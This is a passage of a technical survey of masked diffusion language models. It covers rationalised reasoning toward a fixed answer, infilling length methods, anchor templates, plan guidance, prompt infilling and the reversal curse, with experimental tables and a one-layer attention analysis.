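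If $S(a)$ is clearly positive, the planted answer has changed the reasoning in its favour. If $S(a)$ is near zero, it has not, and the reasoning may contradict the answer or be irrelevant to it. Comparing the answer probabilities with those predicted when the reasoning is fully masked distinguishes these two cases. Reasoning that contradicts the planted answer makes another answer more probable, while irrelevant reasoning barely changes the probabilities.

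The model might also respond to quirks of its own writing that no reader would take as an argument, so a second model should predict the answer from the same reasoning. Because $S(a)$ measures support and not truth, someone also has to check the steps and note where the first false one occurs. A first error in the last line suggests that the model only adjusted the ending, whereas a false premise near the top, like Kylar's six glasses, suggests that the answer influenced the whole calculation.

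The same test could also use fact verification, where a short verdict would be as easy to fix in advance as an arithmetic answer. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studies the justifications that masked diffusion models give in that task.

The test should use both any-order and block decoding. Any-order decoding should produce more confabulation, because the model can write the reasoning backwards from the planted answer, as in the Kylar example. If the model still invents false premises under block decoding, where it writes the premises first, then the answer influences text across the canvas.

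The absurd answer, 98, is the most revealing condition. If a model samples correctly from its usual reasoning, that reasoning should often support 24 but seldom 98. If it supports 98 just as often, the model is generating an argument for whatever number is fixed at the end.

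## How well does text adapt to a fixed ending, template or plan?

A fixed answer to an arithmetic problem is only a few tokens long. Users will often want to fix longer spans, such as the last sentence of a story, the second half of a program, a set of headings or a plan. These provide more information about the missing text, but the user also has to decide how much room to leave around them, and a wrong guess can ruin the result.

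### Fixed endings in stories and code

In 2022, Li, Thickstun and colleagues introduced Diffusion-LM, a small model that adds Gaussian noise to word vectors instead of masking words. In an early test called abductive infilling, the model receives the opening and closing sentences of a very short story and has to write a sentence between them that explains how one led to the other. For example, if a man leaves for work and arrives soaked, the missing sentence might mention a storm and a forgotten umbrella.

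This task tests support quite directly, because a sentence that only shares the topic of the other two explains nothing. The automatic scores are less direct because they measure overlap with sentences that people wrote, so a good explanation that differs from those sentences scores badly. Diffusion-LM is also so different from LLaDA and Dream that we can't infer much about them from its results.

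Most of the recent tests use code, because a computer can check the filling by running it. The HumanEval-Infilling benchmark takes working Python functions, removes one or more lines and keeps the code on both sides. A filling counts as correct if the completed function passes its unit tests. The code after the gap acts as a fixed ending, and it may use variables that only the missing lines can define.

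*DreamOn* (Wu, Zheng et al., 2026) shows two failures of Dream-Coder-7B, a diffusion model for code. In one, the model had to fill in a missing line of a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The line should start a loop and define `idx2` and `elem2`, which the code below the gap uses. Given 4 masks, the model wrote `for elem:`, which is not valid Python and defines neither variable.

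The other function checks whether the brackets in a string match. It counts the open brackets, and the fixed code after the gap returns False if the count falls below zero. The missing line is `elif b == ">":`. Given 16 masks, the model wrote `elif b == ">" and depth > 0:`, followed by a comment. This is valid code and reads smoothly with the lines below it, but the extra condition stops the count from falling below zero. The fixed check therefore never takes effect, and the function wrongly accepts the string `<>>`.

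### Why the size of the gap matters

Both failures arise because the sampler cannot add or remove positions once the user has chosen the number of masks. If the gap is too short, the filling breaks off or omits a necessary part. If the gap is too long, the model still has to fill the remaining positions. At the end of a response it can fill them with end-of-text markers, but its training provides no equivalent for a gap followed by more text.

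Wu and colleagues measured how often Dream-Coder passed the tests with different numbers of masks. They repeated this after fine-tuning the model with their method, DreamOn, which lets the gap change size.

| Masks at the start | One line missing, Dream-Coder | One line missing, with DreamOn | Several lines missing, Dream-Coder | Several lines missing, with DreamOn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.9% | 88.7% | 5.5% | 50.2% |
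| 8 | 61.2% | 90.6% | 14.7% | 53.8% |
| 16 | 72.6% | 91.0% | 27.1% | 56.9% |
| 32 | 62.4% | 91.6% | 39.4% | 60.9% |
| 64 | 55.5% | 92.1% | 43.2% | 63.8% |
| Correct number | 93.3% | 91.6% | 69.0% | 66.6% |

With the correct number of masks, the unmodified model completed 93.3 percent of the functions that were missing one line. Most of its failures at other lengths therefore don't mean that it can't use the fixed code. But the correct length is a hint because it rules out many wrong lines, and a user would not normally know the length.

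DreamOn adds two tokens, "expand" and "delete", to the vocabulary. When the model predicts "expand" at a position, the sampler replaces that position with two masks. When the model predicts "delete", the sampler removes the position, along with everything to its right in the gap if only masks remain there. Wu and colleagues trained the model to use these tokens on about 110,000 Python solutions. They split each solution at random into a beginning, a middle and an end, and masked only the middle. They merged some neighbouring positions into single "expand" targets and added up to 64 "delete" targets at the end of the middle.

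Both tokens are necessary. Without "delete", the score for a single missing line fell to 37.8 percent when the gap started at 64 masks. Without "expand", the score was 25.1 percent when the gap started at 4 masks, almost the same as the unmodified model's.

This fine-tuning also gives the model practice with an intact ending, which ordinary training with scattered masks does not provide. Yet at the correct length, the fine-tuned model scored slightly lower than the original on both tests. DreamOn's gains on these tests therefore seem to come from finding the right length rather than from using the ending better.

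#### Comparison with autoregressive models

Autoregressive code models, which receive the text after the gap in their prompt, provide a useful comparison.

| Model | One line missing | Several lines missing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (autoregressive) | 92.6% | 58.7% |
| Seed-Coder-8B (autoregressive) | 89.7% | 59.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, 64 masks | 48.3% | 21.1% |
| Dream-7B, 64 masks | 48.2% | 21.9% |
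| Dream-7B with DreamOn | 88.6% | 53.3% |
| Dream-Coder-7B with DreamOn | 92.1% | 63.8% |

The best diffusion model matches the best autoregressive model on single-line gaps and leads by about 4.5 points on longer ones. The models differ in training data, so we can't attribute this small lead to the position of the ending. The table does show that an autoregressive model trained to fill gaps can use later code from its prompt about as well as a diffusion model can.

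It is also unclear how much of the success depends on the ending. The code before the gap usually includes a description of what the function should do, and a good programmer could often write the missing line from that alone.

### Estimating the length from the model

Two methods from 2026 find a suitable length without changing the diffusion model. Liu, Yang and Su (2026), in *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly*, use the model's confidence before it has filled in anything. They place $L$ masks in the gap, run the network once and average the highest probability at each masked position:

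$$\Phi(L)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j}\max_{v}\,p_j(v).$$

Here $p_j(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at masked position $j$. This average has a local peak near the correct length. It also falls as the gap grows, whatever the text, because the positions in a long gap are on average further from any visible token. To separate the two effects, they fitted a curve to 100 problems, leaving out lengths close to the correct one:

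$$B(L)=1.00\,e^{-1.77L}+0.56\,e^{-0.06L}+0.24.$$

On this curve, average confidence is about 0.68 for 4 masks and 0.45 for 16, so choosing the length with the highest raw confidence would favour gaps that are too short. The method, CAL, divides $\Phi(L)$ by $B(L)$ and searches for the length with the highest result. It starts from a guess, tries shorter and longer gaps, and stops when several attempts in a row bring no improvement. The search takes 11 to 18 extra runs of the network on average.

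When LLaDA-8B-Base filled in a single missing line, CAL raised the pass rate from 51.0 to 73.6 percent if the search started at 8 masks, but only from 49.0 to 52.6 percent if it started at 32. The missing lines averaged fewer than ten tokens, and the peak is hard to find when the search starts so far from that length. When given the correct length, the model scored 87.6 percent.

The peak shows that before the model has written any tokens, its predictions already depend on whether the gap has room for text that connects the two sides. This suggests that both sides influence a gap of about ten tokens from the start, but we can't tell from this whether the same is true of a whole page.

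The gains were smaller in prose. Liu, Yang and Su removed between 2 and 8 tokens from short stories, scientific abstracts and reviews, and measured the overlap between LLaDA's filling and the original words with BLEU-2, which counts matching words and pairs of words. Averaged over three starting lengths, CAL raised the score from 15.0 to 19.5 for stories, from 15.3 to 19.6 for abstracts and from 9.9 to 12.0 for reviews. The researchers explain that code usually restricts the missing text to a few possibilities, whereas a sentence can continue in many ways with different lengths, which makes the peak less distinct. BLEU-2 also gives low scores to good fillings that are worded differently from the original.

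Xu and colleagues predict the length directly, without a starting guess. They insert a single mask into the gap and run the diffusion model once. A small separate network then estimates the length from the model's internal state at the mask and the average states of the four tokens on each side. Because this estimate may be slightly off, they have the model fill gaps of several neighbouring lengths in parallel and keep the result with the best score. Across five diffusion models and eight benchmarks, this method beat the strongest earlier one by an average of 4.8 points in pass rate on code and 6.0 points in BLEU-2 on text, and it ran 1.82 times faster.

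These methods solve a problem that is most serious for short gaps. If a user fixes the last sentence of a long story, many lengths would be acceptable, and the model can fill spare positions with further events. But the ending must also influence sentences much further away, and filling in a few missing lines of code tests this poorly.

### Anchors inside the response

An anchor is a short fixed marker inside the canvas, such as a heading, and several anchors together form a template. Lee, Kim and Kwak (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential of Diffusion Language Models through Template Infilling*, arrange the canvas as

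$$[\,c,\;A_1,\,M_1,\;A_2,\,M_2,\;\dots,\;A_n,\,M_n\,],$$

where $c$ is the question, each $A_i$ is an anchor and each $M_i$ is a run of masks. They use one template for all problems of the same kind. If the model's least confident prediction in a run of masks falls below a threshold, the sampler lengthens the run, so the anchors after it move along.

In one example, the model is asked how far Sophia can drive on a full 12-gallon tank. She has driven 100 miles since she last filled it, and it takes 4 gallons to fill it again. Under the template's anchor "Given information:", the model listed the miles and the gallons. Under "Proceeding to the next logical step:", it calculated 25 miles per gallon, and after "Therefore, the answer is:" it wrote 25 × 12 = 300. Each part fits its heading, and the steps are sound. Without the template, the model produced repetitive text and incorrect calculations.

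Lee and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics, programming and trip planning. They compared it with no guidance and with ordinary guidance placed before the response. The table shows the average score over the four tasks.

| Model | No guidance | Guidance before the response | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 26.42 | 17.26 | 26.26 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 23.64 | 23.56 | 34.57 |
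| Dream-7B-Base | 7.97 | 4.75 | 26.20 |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 17.00 | 11.61 | 25.61 |

The average gain over no guidance is 9.40 points, but LLaDA-8B-Base did not gain. Guidance before the response did worse than the template in every row. This may be because anchors work better in their place on the canvas than in the prompt, but the two conditions also appear to differ in wording. The paper's diagram uses "Let's think step by step" as the guidance and phrases such as "Verify the question" as anchors.

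#### Minimal templates and shifted anchors

To find out which part of the template helps, Lee and colleagues tested Dream-7B-Base on GSM8K with simpler templates and with the anchors in other places.

| Template | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 8.87% |
| Minimal anchors, fixed spacing | 24.94% |
| Detailed anchors, fixed spacing | 36.00% |
| Detailed anchors, adjustable spacing | 44.58% |
| The same, middle anchor moved towards the start | 40.33% |
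| The same, middle anchor moved towards the end | 43.59% |
| The same, answer anchor moved forward | 43.67% |

In the table, adding minimal anchors contributed the largest improvement, 16 points, followed by more detailed wording at 11 and adjustable spacing at just under 9. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the largest improvement to adjustable spacing. Moving the anchors made little difference. With 1,319 test problems, a one-point change could easily be chance, and only the drop of about 4 points when the middle anchor was placed early is probably real.

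A minimal template contains no information about the problem, so its benefit must come mostly from the form it imposes. One likely reason it helps is that Dream tends to end its responses too soon when it can fill the canvas in any order. An anchor near the end of the canvas makes an early end-of-text marker implausible and leaves the space before the anchor open for reasoning.

### When anchors make the reasoning worse

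The template's gain started from a low baseline. *Dynamic Infilling Anchors for Format-Constrained Generation in Diffusion Large Language Models* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same base model scored 68.99 percent on GSM8K without anchors, far above the 44.58 percent it reached with the best template. The two experiments used different prompts, lengths and decoding settings, but the comparison suggests that the template recovered part of the accuracy lost to an unfavourable decoding setup and did not raise the model above its normal ability.

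Han and colleagues wanted responses in a strict format, with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. Placing the tags at fixed positions enforces this format but also limits the reasoning to the space between its tags. If a calculation needs 120 tokens and the closing tag comes after 100, the model has to stop in the middle or leave out steps, and it fills in the answer from unfinished work. If the calculation needs only 50 tokens, the model tends to repeat itself or add unnecessary text.

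Their own method, Dynamic Infilling Anchors, decides where to put the closing tag as follows:

1. Write the opening tag at the start of a short block of masks.
2. Run the network once and check whether it predicts a closing tag, or part of one, with enough confidence anywhere in the block.
3. If it doesn't, add four masks and try again, up to a maximum length.
4. Once a closing tag appears, fix it there and remove the masks after it.
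5. Mask the space between the tags again and generate the reasoning over many steps.
6. Repeat the procedure for the answer, with the finished reasoning visible.

The Dream-7B results show how much rigid tags can hurt performance. Accuracy is the share of responses that contain the correct answer, and the format score is the share that follow the required format completely.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K format | MATH accuracy | MATH format |
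|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, format requested in the prompt | 68.99% | 0% | 25.14% | 0% |
| Tags at fixed positions | 14.86% | 58.83% | 21.52% | 29.10% |
| Dynamic Infilling Anchors | 46.78% | 72.63% | 20.08% | 76.82% |

On GSM8K, moving the tags to suitable positions more than tripled accuracy but left it 22 points below that of the base model without fixed tags. On MATH, a set of competition problems, moving the tags did not improve accuracy. The method is useful when the format is required, but the fixed tags don't improve the model's reasoning.

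Rigid anchors did even worse when the model had to turn short biographies into JSON, a structured data format. Only 0.01 percent of the outputs were valid, compared with 79.84 percent for the dynamic version. Dream-7B-Instruct reached 66.74 percent from instructions in the prompt alone, under a lenient method for extracting the result. Names, dates and occupations vary in length, so fixed gaps for them will rarely be the right length.

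#### A single answer anchor

Horvitz and colleagues use a lighter template with a single anchor, the marker before the answer block. With this template, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.6 to 79.4 percent for LLaDA-8B-Instruct and fell from 80.1 to 79.8 percent for Dream-7B-Instruct. On competition problems, accuracy fell from 33.8 to 33.4 percent for LLaDA and rose from 33.4 to 35.6 percent for Dream. These changes are small enough to be mostly chance. The marker may add so little because both models are instruction-tuned and usually give their answers in a recognisable form without it.

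### Does the model follow the content of a plan?

Unlike headings, a plan can describe how to solve a particular problem. St Sauver (2026), in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an autoregressive model, to write a plan of about 100 tokens for each GSM8K problem without seeing the correct answer. A typical plan gives the strategy in a sentence and lists the important quantities. LLaDA-8B-Instruct then wrote the solution, with the plan placed after the question in its prompt. Its accuracy rose from 75.6 to 87.2 percent.

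This is an easier case than a fixed ending because the plan is in the prompt rather than the response, and LLaDA was fine-tuned to respond to prompts that were always complete. But St Sauver also changed the fixed text and measured the effect, which most work on endings and anchors does not do.

| Text added to the prompt | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plan with a plausible but wrong strategy | 59.3% |
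| Plan for a different problem | 71.0% |
| Correct strategy with changed numbers | 74.5% |
| Nothing | 75.6% |
| Random tokens | 78.2% |
| Correct plan with its words shuffled | 80.0% |
| Correct plan | 86.9% |

The model uses the content of the plan. It scored almost 28 points higher with a correct plan than with a plan that had a wrong strategy, although the two plans have much the same form. Shuffling the words of the correct plan removed about 7 of the 11 points it had added. Random tokens appeared to add 2.6 points, but this may be due to chance, since each of these tests used a single run.

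Changing the numbers in a plan removed the plan's entire benefit for LLaDA, lowering accuracy to 1.1 points below the score without a plan. Because that gap is small, St Sauver concludes that LLaDA follows a plan's strategy but is robust to its numbers. The result should instead be compared with the 86.9 percent LLaDA scored with the unaltered plan, because it should have scored close to that if it took the strategy from the plan and the numbers from the question. LLaDA may have copied some of the wrong numbers, or the conflict between plan and question may have disrupted its reasoning in another way.

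The quality of the plan matters too. Plans by Llama 3.2 3B, a small autoregressive model, lowered accuracy to 68.8 percent, and LLaDA's own plans left it almost unchanged at 74.9 percent. Plans that gave away the answer explain little of the gain from better plans. When LLaDA wrote responses of at most 128 tokens, it solved 80.1 percent of the problems whose plan did not contain the answer, compared with 69.0 percent of all problems when it had no plan.

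St Sauver examined 169 errors that LLaDA made with a good planner. In 100 of them, the plan was right but the calculation was wrong, and in 27 the plan had misled the model. He found none in which the model ignored the plan. So the overall structure of the solutions usually adapts to the plan, but a correct plan doesn't ensure that every step is correct.

#### Do diffusion models benefit more?

St Sauver suggests that plans are especially useful to diffusion models, because these models have to coordinate distant parts of a text before much of it exists. The evidence is mixed. The same plans raised the GSM8K score of Llama 3.1 8B, an autoregressive model, by 5.7 points, about half of LLaDA's gain. On the programming test HumanEval, LLaDA gained 12.8 points and Llama 1.3. But on competition mathematics, Llama gained slightly more (6.6 points against 6.0). On Countdown, a number puzzle, both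 models rose from 19.1 to 31.2 percent, and identical scores from two different models are surprising enough to need checking.

St Sauver also measured attention in 10 problems. At the first step, the plan made up 24.0 percent of the text but received 42.6 percent of the attention from response positions. By the last step, its share of attention had fallen to 25.2 percent. This is consistent with the plan guiding the early steps. However, harmful plans and random tokens also received extra attention at the start, when almost everything else was masked. The accuracy scores in the table are therefore much better evidence that the model uses the plan.

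To test directly whether the plan's position matters, one could put the same plan at the end of the canvas and have the model write the solution above it. If accuracy stayed high, the model could use a plan placed before or after the solution. A large drop would suggest that the model depends on instructions coming before the response, as they usually do.

### Why instruction-tuned models can't fill in a prompt

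Some evidence suggests that this order matters. In *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026) masked 128 tokens at the start of a GSM8K prompt and asked the public LLaDA-8B-Instruct model to restore them from the text that followed. The model filled them with end-of-text markers.

The cause is supervised fine-tuning, which masks only the responses for both LLaDA and Dream, so the models don't practice restoring prompts during this stage. Fine-tuning also teaches them to fill unused space with end-of-text markers, which probably explains why LLaDA wrote these markers in the prompt. LLaDA can write reasoning above a fixed answer because both are inside the response, where fine-tuning did mask tokens.

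Fujinuma and Sakaguchi changed this stage to mask the prompt and the response together, as LLaDA's first training stage does with whole texts. The model therefore also learns to predict parts of the prompt from the response. Its architecture stays the same.

They tested the result on prompts that ask a model to grade other models' answers. Each prompt contains instructions and a description of the scores. They masked parts of each prompt, supplied a few graded examples, and let LLaDA fill in the rest. The model then used the completed prompt to grade new answers. The table shows how closely its ranking matched that of human graders on BigGen-Bench, a set of 2,780 varied examples. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation.

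| Training of LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Public model, no further training | 0.078 |
| Further training, only responses masked | 0.406 |
| Further training, prompts and responses masked | 0.548 |

Masking the prompts helped, but most of the improvement came from further training on grading examples, even with the prompts visible. The score also combines two abilities, because a model can agree with human graders by using a better prompt or by grading better.

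On SummEval, a set of graded summaries, the effect of masking prompts in training depended on the template. With a template written by Claude, masking raised the correlation from 0.058 to 0.345. With the template from the training data, masking lowered the correlation from 0.504 to 0.465 according to the paper's table, but the paper's text gives different figures that show an increase. The difference may be smaller with this template because the model has seen it often enough to restore it without training on masked prompts.

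One prompt originally described five levels of quality, from "very poor" to "excellent". LLaDA replaced these descriptions with "Score of 1.0", "Score of 1.2", "Score of 1.8", "Score of 4.8" and "Score of 5.0", matching the style of the decimal scores in the examples. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi found that this encouraged the model to give decimal scores, which improved its agreement with people. The earlier text adapted mainly to the form of the scores in the later text, and no longer explained what quality of summary each score represented.

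## Does filling text in either direction overcome the reversal curse?

A model given a fixed ending can fill in the right names and facts before it only if it can recall them from that ending. Autoregressive models often can't recall facts in the reverse of the order in which they learned them in training, a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. A model trained on "The capital of France is Paris" may name the capital of France but fail to say which country has Paris as its capital.

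The reversal curse concerns knowledge in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Strong models can often reverse a fact stated in the prompt. "A is B" is shorthand, because reversing a fact usually changes the relation too. For example, the reverse of "Alice is the parent of Bob" is "Bob is the child of Alice".

On a canvas, there are two ways to ask a model for Alice when only Bob is known.

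| Position of the gap | Text on the canvas |
|---|---|
| Before the fixed name, as in training | ? is the parent of Bob |
| After the fixed name | Bob is the child of ? |

In the first arrangement, the experimenter keeps the training sentence, fixes Bob and masks Alice. Random masking gives the model practice at this, since some training steps hide Alice and leave Bob visible. A fixed ending creates the same arrangement, with the gap before the known text. Tests of the reversal curse mostly use the second arrangement, where a question mentions Bob and the answer comes after it. This is harder than clamping, because the model has to apply what it learned in one arrangement to the other.

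### The poem test

Nie and colleagues tested LLaDA, with no extra training, on 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems. They gave the model one line and asked for either the next line or the previous one. In both cases the question included the known line, so the model always wrote its answer after the known line.

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 51.8% | 45.6% |
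| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 82.7% | 34.3% |

LLaDA scored about 6 points lower when asked for the previous line of a poem instead of the next, whereas Qwen2.5 dropped 38 points and GPT-4o dropped 48. But LLaDA's drop is small partly because it did much worse than the others at giving the next line. At giving the previous line, it beat Qwen2.5 by 7.6 points, or about 38 poems. This lead is roughly 2.4 standard errors if we treat the scores as independent, so it is probably real but not large.

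Two of GPT-4o's mistakes show the difference between recalling a line and writing one that fits. One question asked for the line before "The night is quiet and the spring mountain is empty", by the Tang poet Wang Wei. LLaDA correctly answered with his line about people at rest and falling osmanthus flowers. GPT-4o gave "After fresh rain on the empty mountain", which fits in subject and style and also mentions an empty mountain, but comes from another of his poems. For another of Wang Wei's lines, about hearing only voices, GPT-4o supplied a line about falling blossoms and attributed both to a different poet.

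Nobody knows how often these poems appeared in each model's training data, or in what form. A web page with a quiz question about which line comes before a quoted one would teach an autoregressive model the reverse direction too. Dream and later diffusion models also seem to have no published poem scores. In their 2026 paper on iLLaDA, Nie and colleagues list reversal among the strengths of bidirectional diffusion models but credit earlier work for the finding.

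### Teaching models facts in one direction

More recent tests control the direction by fine-tuning models on a set of facts. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained five models this way, then asked about the same facts in both directions. The table shows the percentage of exact matches, averaged over three runs. T-REx is a collection of facts that link an entity to a description.

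| Trained direction | LLaDA, trained | LLaDA, reverse | Dream, trained | Dream, reverse | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Qwen2.5-7B, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 76.7 | 48.3 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 89.9 | 0.5 |
| Child to parent | 87.7 | 43.7 | 83.0 | 54.0 | 89.0 | 1.4 |
| T-REx | 92.3 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 35.0 | 89.8 | 2.3 |

Comparing Dream with Qwen2.5 is especially useful because Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights. Masked training evidently changed how the model learns new facts, even though Dream still behaves like Qwen2.5 in some other ways. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer autoregressive model designed for reasoning, did little better than Qwen2.5. It learned the parent-child facts almost perfectly but reversed at most 3 percent of them. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of the autoregressive models, reversing 15.9 percent of these facts.

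He, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *DiffER*. They trained LLaDA-8B-Base on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", followed by question-and-answer training in the same direction. The model then named 92.0 percent of the parents when asked "Who is A's parent?" but only 46.7 percent of the children when asked "Who is B's child?". The second score is close to the 43.7 percent that Jeon and colleagues found for LLaDA. The two papers draw different conclusions from these scores, and both are right. *DiffER* compares the score with the same model's forward score and concludes that diffusion models still suffer from the curse. Jeon and colleagues compare theirs with the near-zero scores of autoregressive models and conclude that masking greatly reduces the curse.

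The wording of the question also had a large effect. The table shows LLaDA's accuracy after training on the question "A's parent is whom?".

| Question | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% |

The second question asks for the same parent as the first, in the direction of training, yet accuracy falls more than it does for the reverse question in the last row. When He and colleagues trained the model on "A is whose child?" instead, it correctly answered only 0.26 percent of questions of the form "Who is B's child?". We therefore can't attribute the whole drop to the change of direction, because much of it also occurs when only the wording changes.

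Direction does seem to be the problem for a second set of facts, about companies and their chief executives. After learning to name a company's chief executive, LLaDA scored 83.7 percent on that question and 77.8 percent on a reworded version. It scored 0.35 and 0.29 percent on the two reverse questions, which gave the executive and asked for the company. He and colleagues blame an imbalance in the data. Another possibility is that the parent-child set is easier, because LLaDA may already have learned something about the celebrities in it, such as Johnny Depp, and because parents and children often share a surname.

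About 27 percent of the model's errors in an initial test involved broken names, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn". He and colleagues then masked whole names in training, so that the model could not complete a name from its visible half. They also added 200 facts stated in both directions and 200 exercises in inferring the inverse relation. Together, the three changes raised the score on "Who is B's child?" from 46.7 to 49.8 percent, and on the reverse company questions from below 1 to just under 3 percent. These gains are too small to show that the method solves the reversal curse.

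### Why random masking is only half the explanation

The usual explanation for LLaDA's advantage is that random masking trains the model in both directions, but Jeon and colleagues point out that this is incomplete. Masking "Alice" in "Alice is the parent of Bob" teaches the model to predict Alice when Bob comes after the mask, while the reverse question requires predicting Alice when Bob comes before it. These are different conditional probabilities, and improving one need not improve the other, since a network could in principle learn a separate rule for each order.

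To find the missing link, they analyse a simplified Transformer with a single attention layer. The network computes a score for each candidate token in a gap and converts the scores into probabilities. The score of candidate $A$ is

$$z_A=\sum_k \alpha_k\,Y_{A,x^k}.$$

The sum runs over all positions $k$, and $x^k$ is the token at position $k$. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the share of the gap's attention that goes to position $k$. $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly the presence of token $B$ supports token $A$ as the answer.

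LLaDA and Dream both encode position with RoPE, which rotates the vectors used to calculate attention by an angle that depends on distance. RoPE doesn't alter the vectors that carry each token's content. In the one-layer model, position can therefore change $\alpha_k$ but not $Y_{A,B}$, so the same stored value is available whether Bob comes before or after the gap.

Training on "? is the parent of Bob" increases this value. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for recovering $A$, $p(A)$ is the probability the model currently gives to $A$, and $\alpha_B$ is the attention on $B$, then

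$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{A,B}}\le-\alpha_B\,\big(1-p(A)\big)<0.$$

To reduce the loss, each training step raises $Y_{A,B}$ and lowers $Y_{C,B}$ for every wrong candidate $C$. Suppose, with invented figures, that training has raised $Y_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}$ to 4. If Bob receives 80 percent of the gap's attention in the trained arrangement and 50 percent in the reverse one, Bob adds 3.2 and 2 to Alice's score, respectively. This multiplies Alice's odds against a candidate whose score does not change by about 25 in the trained arrangement and 7 in the reverse one. The same training therefore helps the reverse prediction too, but by less.

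An autoregressive model trained on the same sentence predicts Bob from Alice, which strengthens $Y_{\text{Bob},\text{Alice}}$. It never predicts Alice from Bob, because Bob comes after Alice, so the value needed for the reverse question gets no update. Jeon and colleagues prove that, in a two-token version of the problem, a model starting from zero weights can learn the forward direction perfectly while the reverse stays at random guessing.

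A stored value helps only if the gap attends to Bob, and the theory is less secure on this point. Jeon and colleagues prove that, for equal distances on either side of the gap, the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average. With standard settings, the correlation is at least 0.337 for distances of up to 50 tokens. But the proof assumes a particular statistical relation between the vectors, which nobody has shown to hold in working models.

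They also calculate what one training step in the original arrangement does to the reverse loss. The effect through Bob's stored values depends on how well the two gradients (the directions of steepest change in the two losses) agree. Their inner product, written out, is

$$\alpha_B^{\text{fwd}}\alpha_B^{\text{rev}}\Big[(1-p_{\text{fwd}}(A))(1-p_{\text{rev}}(A))+\sum_{C\ne A}p_{\text{fwd}}(C)\,p_{\text{rev}}(C)\Big].$$

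Here "fwd" marks the trained arrangement and "rev" the reverse one. Every term is positive, so a small enough update to these values lowers both losses. The formula leaves out the changes to attention and does not predict the model's final accuracy.

### Testing the theory in small and large models

Jeon and colleagues built a task in which each text contains a lowercase letter, its capital and some zeros. In training, the lowercase letter always came first, as in dD0 or d0D. At test time, the model saw the capital and had to recover the lowercase letter either before or after it. With texts of 10 tokens, a one-layer masked model with RoPE got 99.3 percent right in the trained order and 43.1 percent in the reverse order. At lengths of 20, 30 and 40, its reverse accuracy ranged from 33.9 to 55.7 percent. At every length, an autoregressive model of similar size got at least 99.8 percent right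 in the trained order and 0 percent in reverse.

They then kept the task and training the same and changed only how the model represents position. Learned absolute embeddings add position information to each token's content, so the model no longer has a single $Y_{A,B}$ for all positions. ALiBi, another relative method, leaves the content unchanged and adds a distance-based amount to the attention score.

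| Position method | Trained order, 10 tokens | Reverse order, 10 tokens | Trained order, 20 tokens | Reverse order, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 98.3% | 11.5% | 97.8% | 27.8% |
| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

This is the best evidence for the theory, because all three models were trained with random masking and learned the original order, yet their ability to reverse it varied widely. It doesn't show that ALiBi is better for language, because a model can succeed at this task without using word order at all. In ordinary text, such a model would confuse "the dog bit the man" with "the man bit the dog".

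Jeon and colleagues measured three quantities in LLaDA and Dream that the theory predicts should change together. During training on parent-child facts in one direction, the attention scores for the known name were positively correlated across the two arrangements, the gradients of the two losses agreed in direction, and the probability of the correct reverse answer rose. The pattern was weaker and less regular in Dream, possibly because of its autoregressive origin. These measurements are consistent with the one-layer account but don't establish how much of the reverse accuracy it explains in a network with about 30 layers. The theory also assumes the model knows that "child of" is the inverse of "parent of". LLaDA fails when a question uses unfamiliar wording, possibly because this assumption doesn't hold there.

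### Evidence for separate entries

A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions might use a single representation of that fact for both. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found little sign of this. The paper did not test diffusion models, but its masked models, BERT-Large and a small Transformer trained from scratch, use attention in both directions, as LLaDA does.

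They also tested a fix for the reversal curse in autoregressive models, mainly on Gemma-3 4B. Each training example contained a sentence with some words masked, followed by the complete sentence. If "Alice" is masked and "Bob" is not, the model has to write "Alice" after reading "Bob". The model still writes from left to right, but it is also trained to predict the first name from the second.

Unlike Jeon and colleagues, they showed the models many facts in both directions to teach them that the relations were reversible. They then tested reversal on facts that had appeared in only one direction. Ordinary next-token training left accuracy near zero, while both kinds of masked training raised it. In another condition, they never masked the source, which is the entity that the reverse question asks for.

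| Test set | Masked model | Autoregressive model with masked copies | Source never masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Attention in both directions is therefore not enough to overcome the reversal curse, even in a model that has seen many other facts reversed. The model must also have predicted the source of the fact in question during training. On the simple facts, masking the source was almost enough for the autoregressive model, but the masked model succeeded reliably only if training masked both the source and the target.

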